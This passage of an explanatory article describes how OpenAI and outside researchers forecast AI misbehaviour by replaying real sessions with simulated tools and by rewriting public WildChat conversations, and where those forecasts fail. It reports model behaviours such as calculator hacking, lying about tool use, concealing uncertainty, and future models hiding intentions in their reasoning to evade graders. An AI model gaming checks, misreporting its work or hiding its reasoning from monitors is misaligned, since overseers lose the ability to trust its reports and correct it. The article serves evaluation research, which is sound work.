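A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, which OpenAI has on record. A coding agent's next action can also depend on files, network services and the results of hundreds of earlier tool calls. The files may have changed since the original session, and an unreleased model could damage live systems if given access to them. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, much as Petri's auditor does. They tested this approach on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent.

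The simulator had four sources of information that an auditor inventing a whole scene would lack:

- The original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result, including a temporary fault.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions.
- Access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

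A judge model then received the real end of a session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. The 49.5% is well above the 32.8% in the audits by Kissane and colleagues, though those used a different judge. Replays have the advantage that a real person set the task.

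The team had improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds, alternating with improvements to the judge, so a judge not used in this process would be a stricter test. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4 and may overlook the same mistakes.

A better check is to compare the simulation's failure rates with real ones. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, "just about, within error bars". The replays predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues do not report GPT-5.5's real rates for comparison. They also note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. If a new model tries something no earlier model did, the simulator has to invent more of what follows, and these are the cases where realism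 matters most to evaluators.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse in UK AISI's simulated exercises, but the two results are compatible because ordinary office tasks probably include few situations that could lead an agent to attack anyone.

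Fewer flags could also mean that the graders missed more. Graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or learn to hide their intentions. A drop in the flagged rate would then look like an improvement in behaviour.

### A public collection in place of private logs

All these results come from OpenAI's own staff, and outsiders can't repeat the main comparison without the company's private logs. Williams and colleagues therefore tested whether those logs could be replaced with WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

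Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for conversations two or three years old. The WildChat forecasts were less useful for choosing between models. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking reappeared at a rate similar to that in real use, although neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had introduced it.

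For six categories of failure connected with tools and long tasks, including fabricated facts and lying about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Conversations this short give a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

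Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty grew about threefold, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

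Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare companies. They collected responses to 10,000 prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

Scores from everyday chats and invented high-stakes scenes agree surprisingly closely. Either everyday failures show how a model would behave in extreme situations, or both scores mainly reflect general quality, such as following instructions and not making things up. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right. To check, evaluators could remove the part of each score that general ability predicts, as Taori and colleagues did for image recognition, and see whether the rankings still agree.

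The judge may also have favoured models that share its maker's rules. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. No one at OpenAI has been able to check the forecasts based on WildChat against other companies' traffic either, because each company keeps its logs private.

### Failures too rare or too new for the logs

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages, OpenAI would need about 30 million replays, 23 times as many conversations as the study used.

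Forecasts are unreliable even for rates somewhat above this limit. The predicted rate for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, amounts to two or three bad replies in a sample of 200,000, so one more or fewer would change the forecast by a third or more.

The team also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic above a rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least ten. The audit of real conversations found nothing new, which is consistent with the prediction. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more, and the only evidence for that is its success in detecting calculator hacking. Even if the assumption is right, a service that sends ten million replies a day could produce nearly 300 cases daily without exceeding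 the limit.

Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling to make better use of the rare situations in the logs, but this would not help with situations missing from the logs.

New abilities are the main source of such situations. The forecasts worked reasonably well between versions of GPT-5 released a few months apart, which people could use in much the same way. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the forecasts would work as well after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model can manage a company's accounts for a week without supervision, people will give it tasks they never gave the old one, and the old logs won't contain those tasks to replay.

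When OpenAI developed models for long tasks, it found that they became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Rewriting one reply in a short chat would not reveal this problem, because the model never has to remember an instruction from hours earlier. OpenAI instead built adversarial tests from failures it had observed in these longer tasks, and reports that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use.
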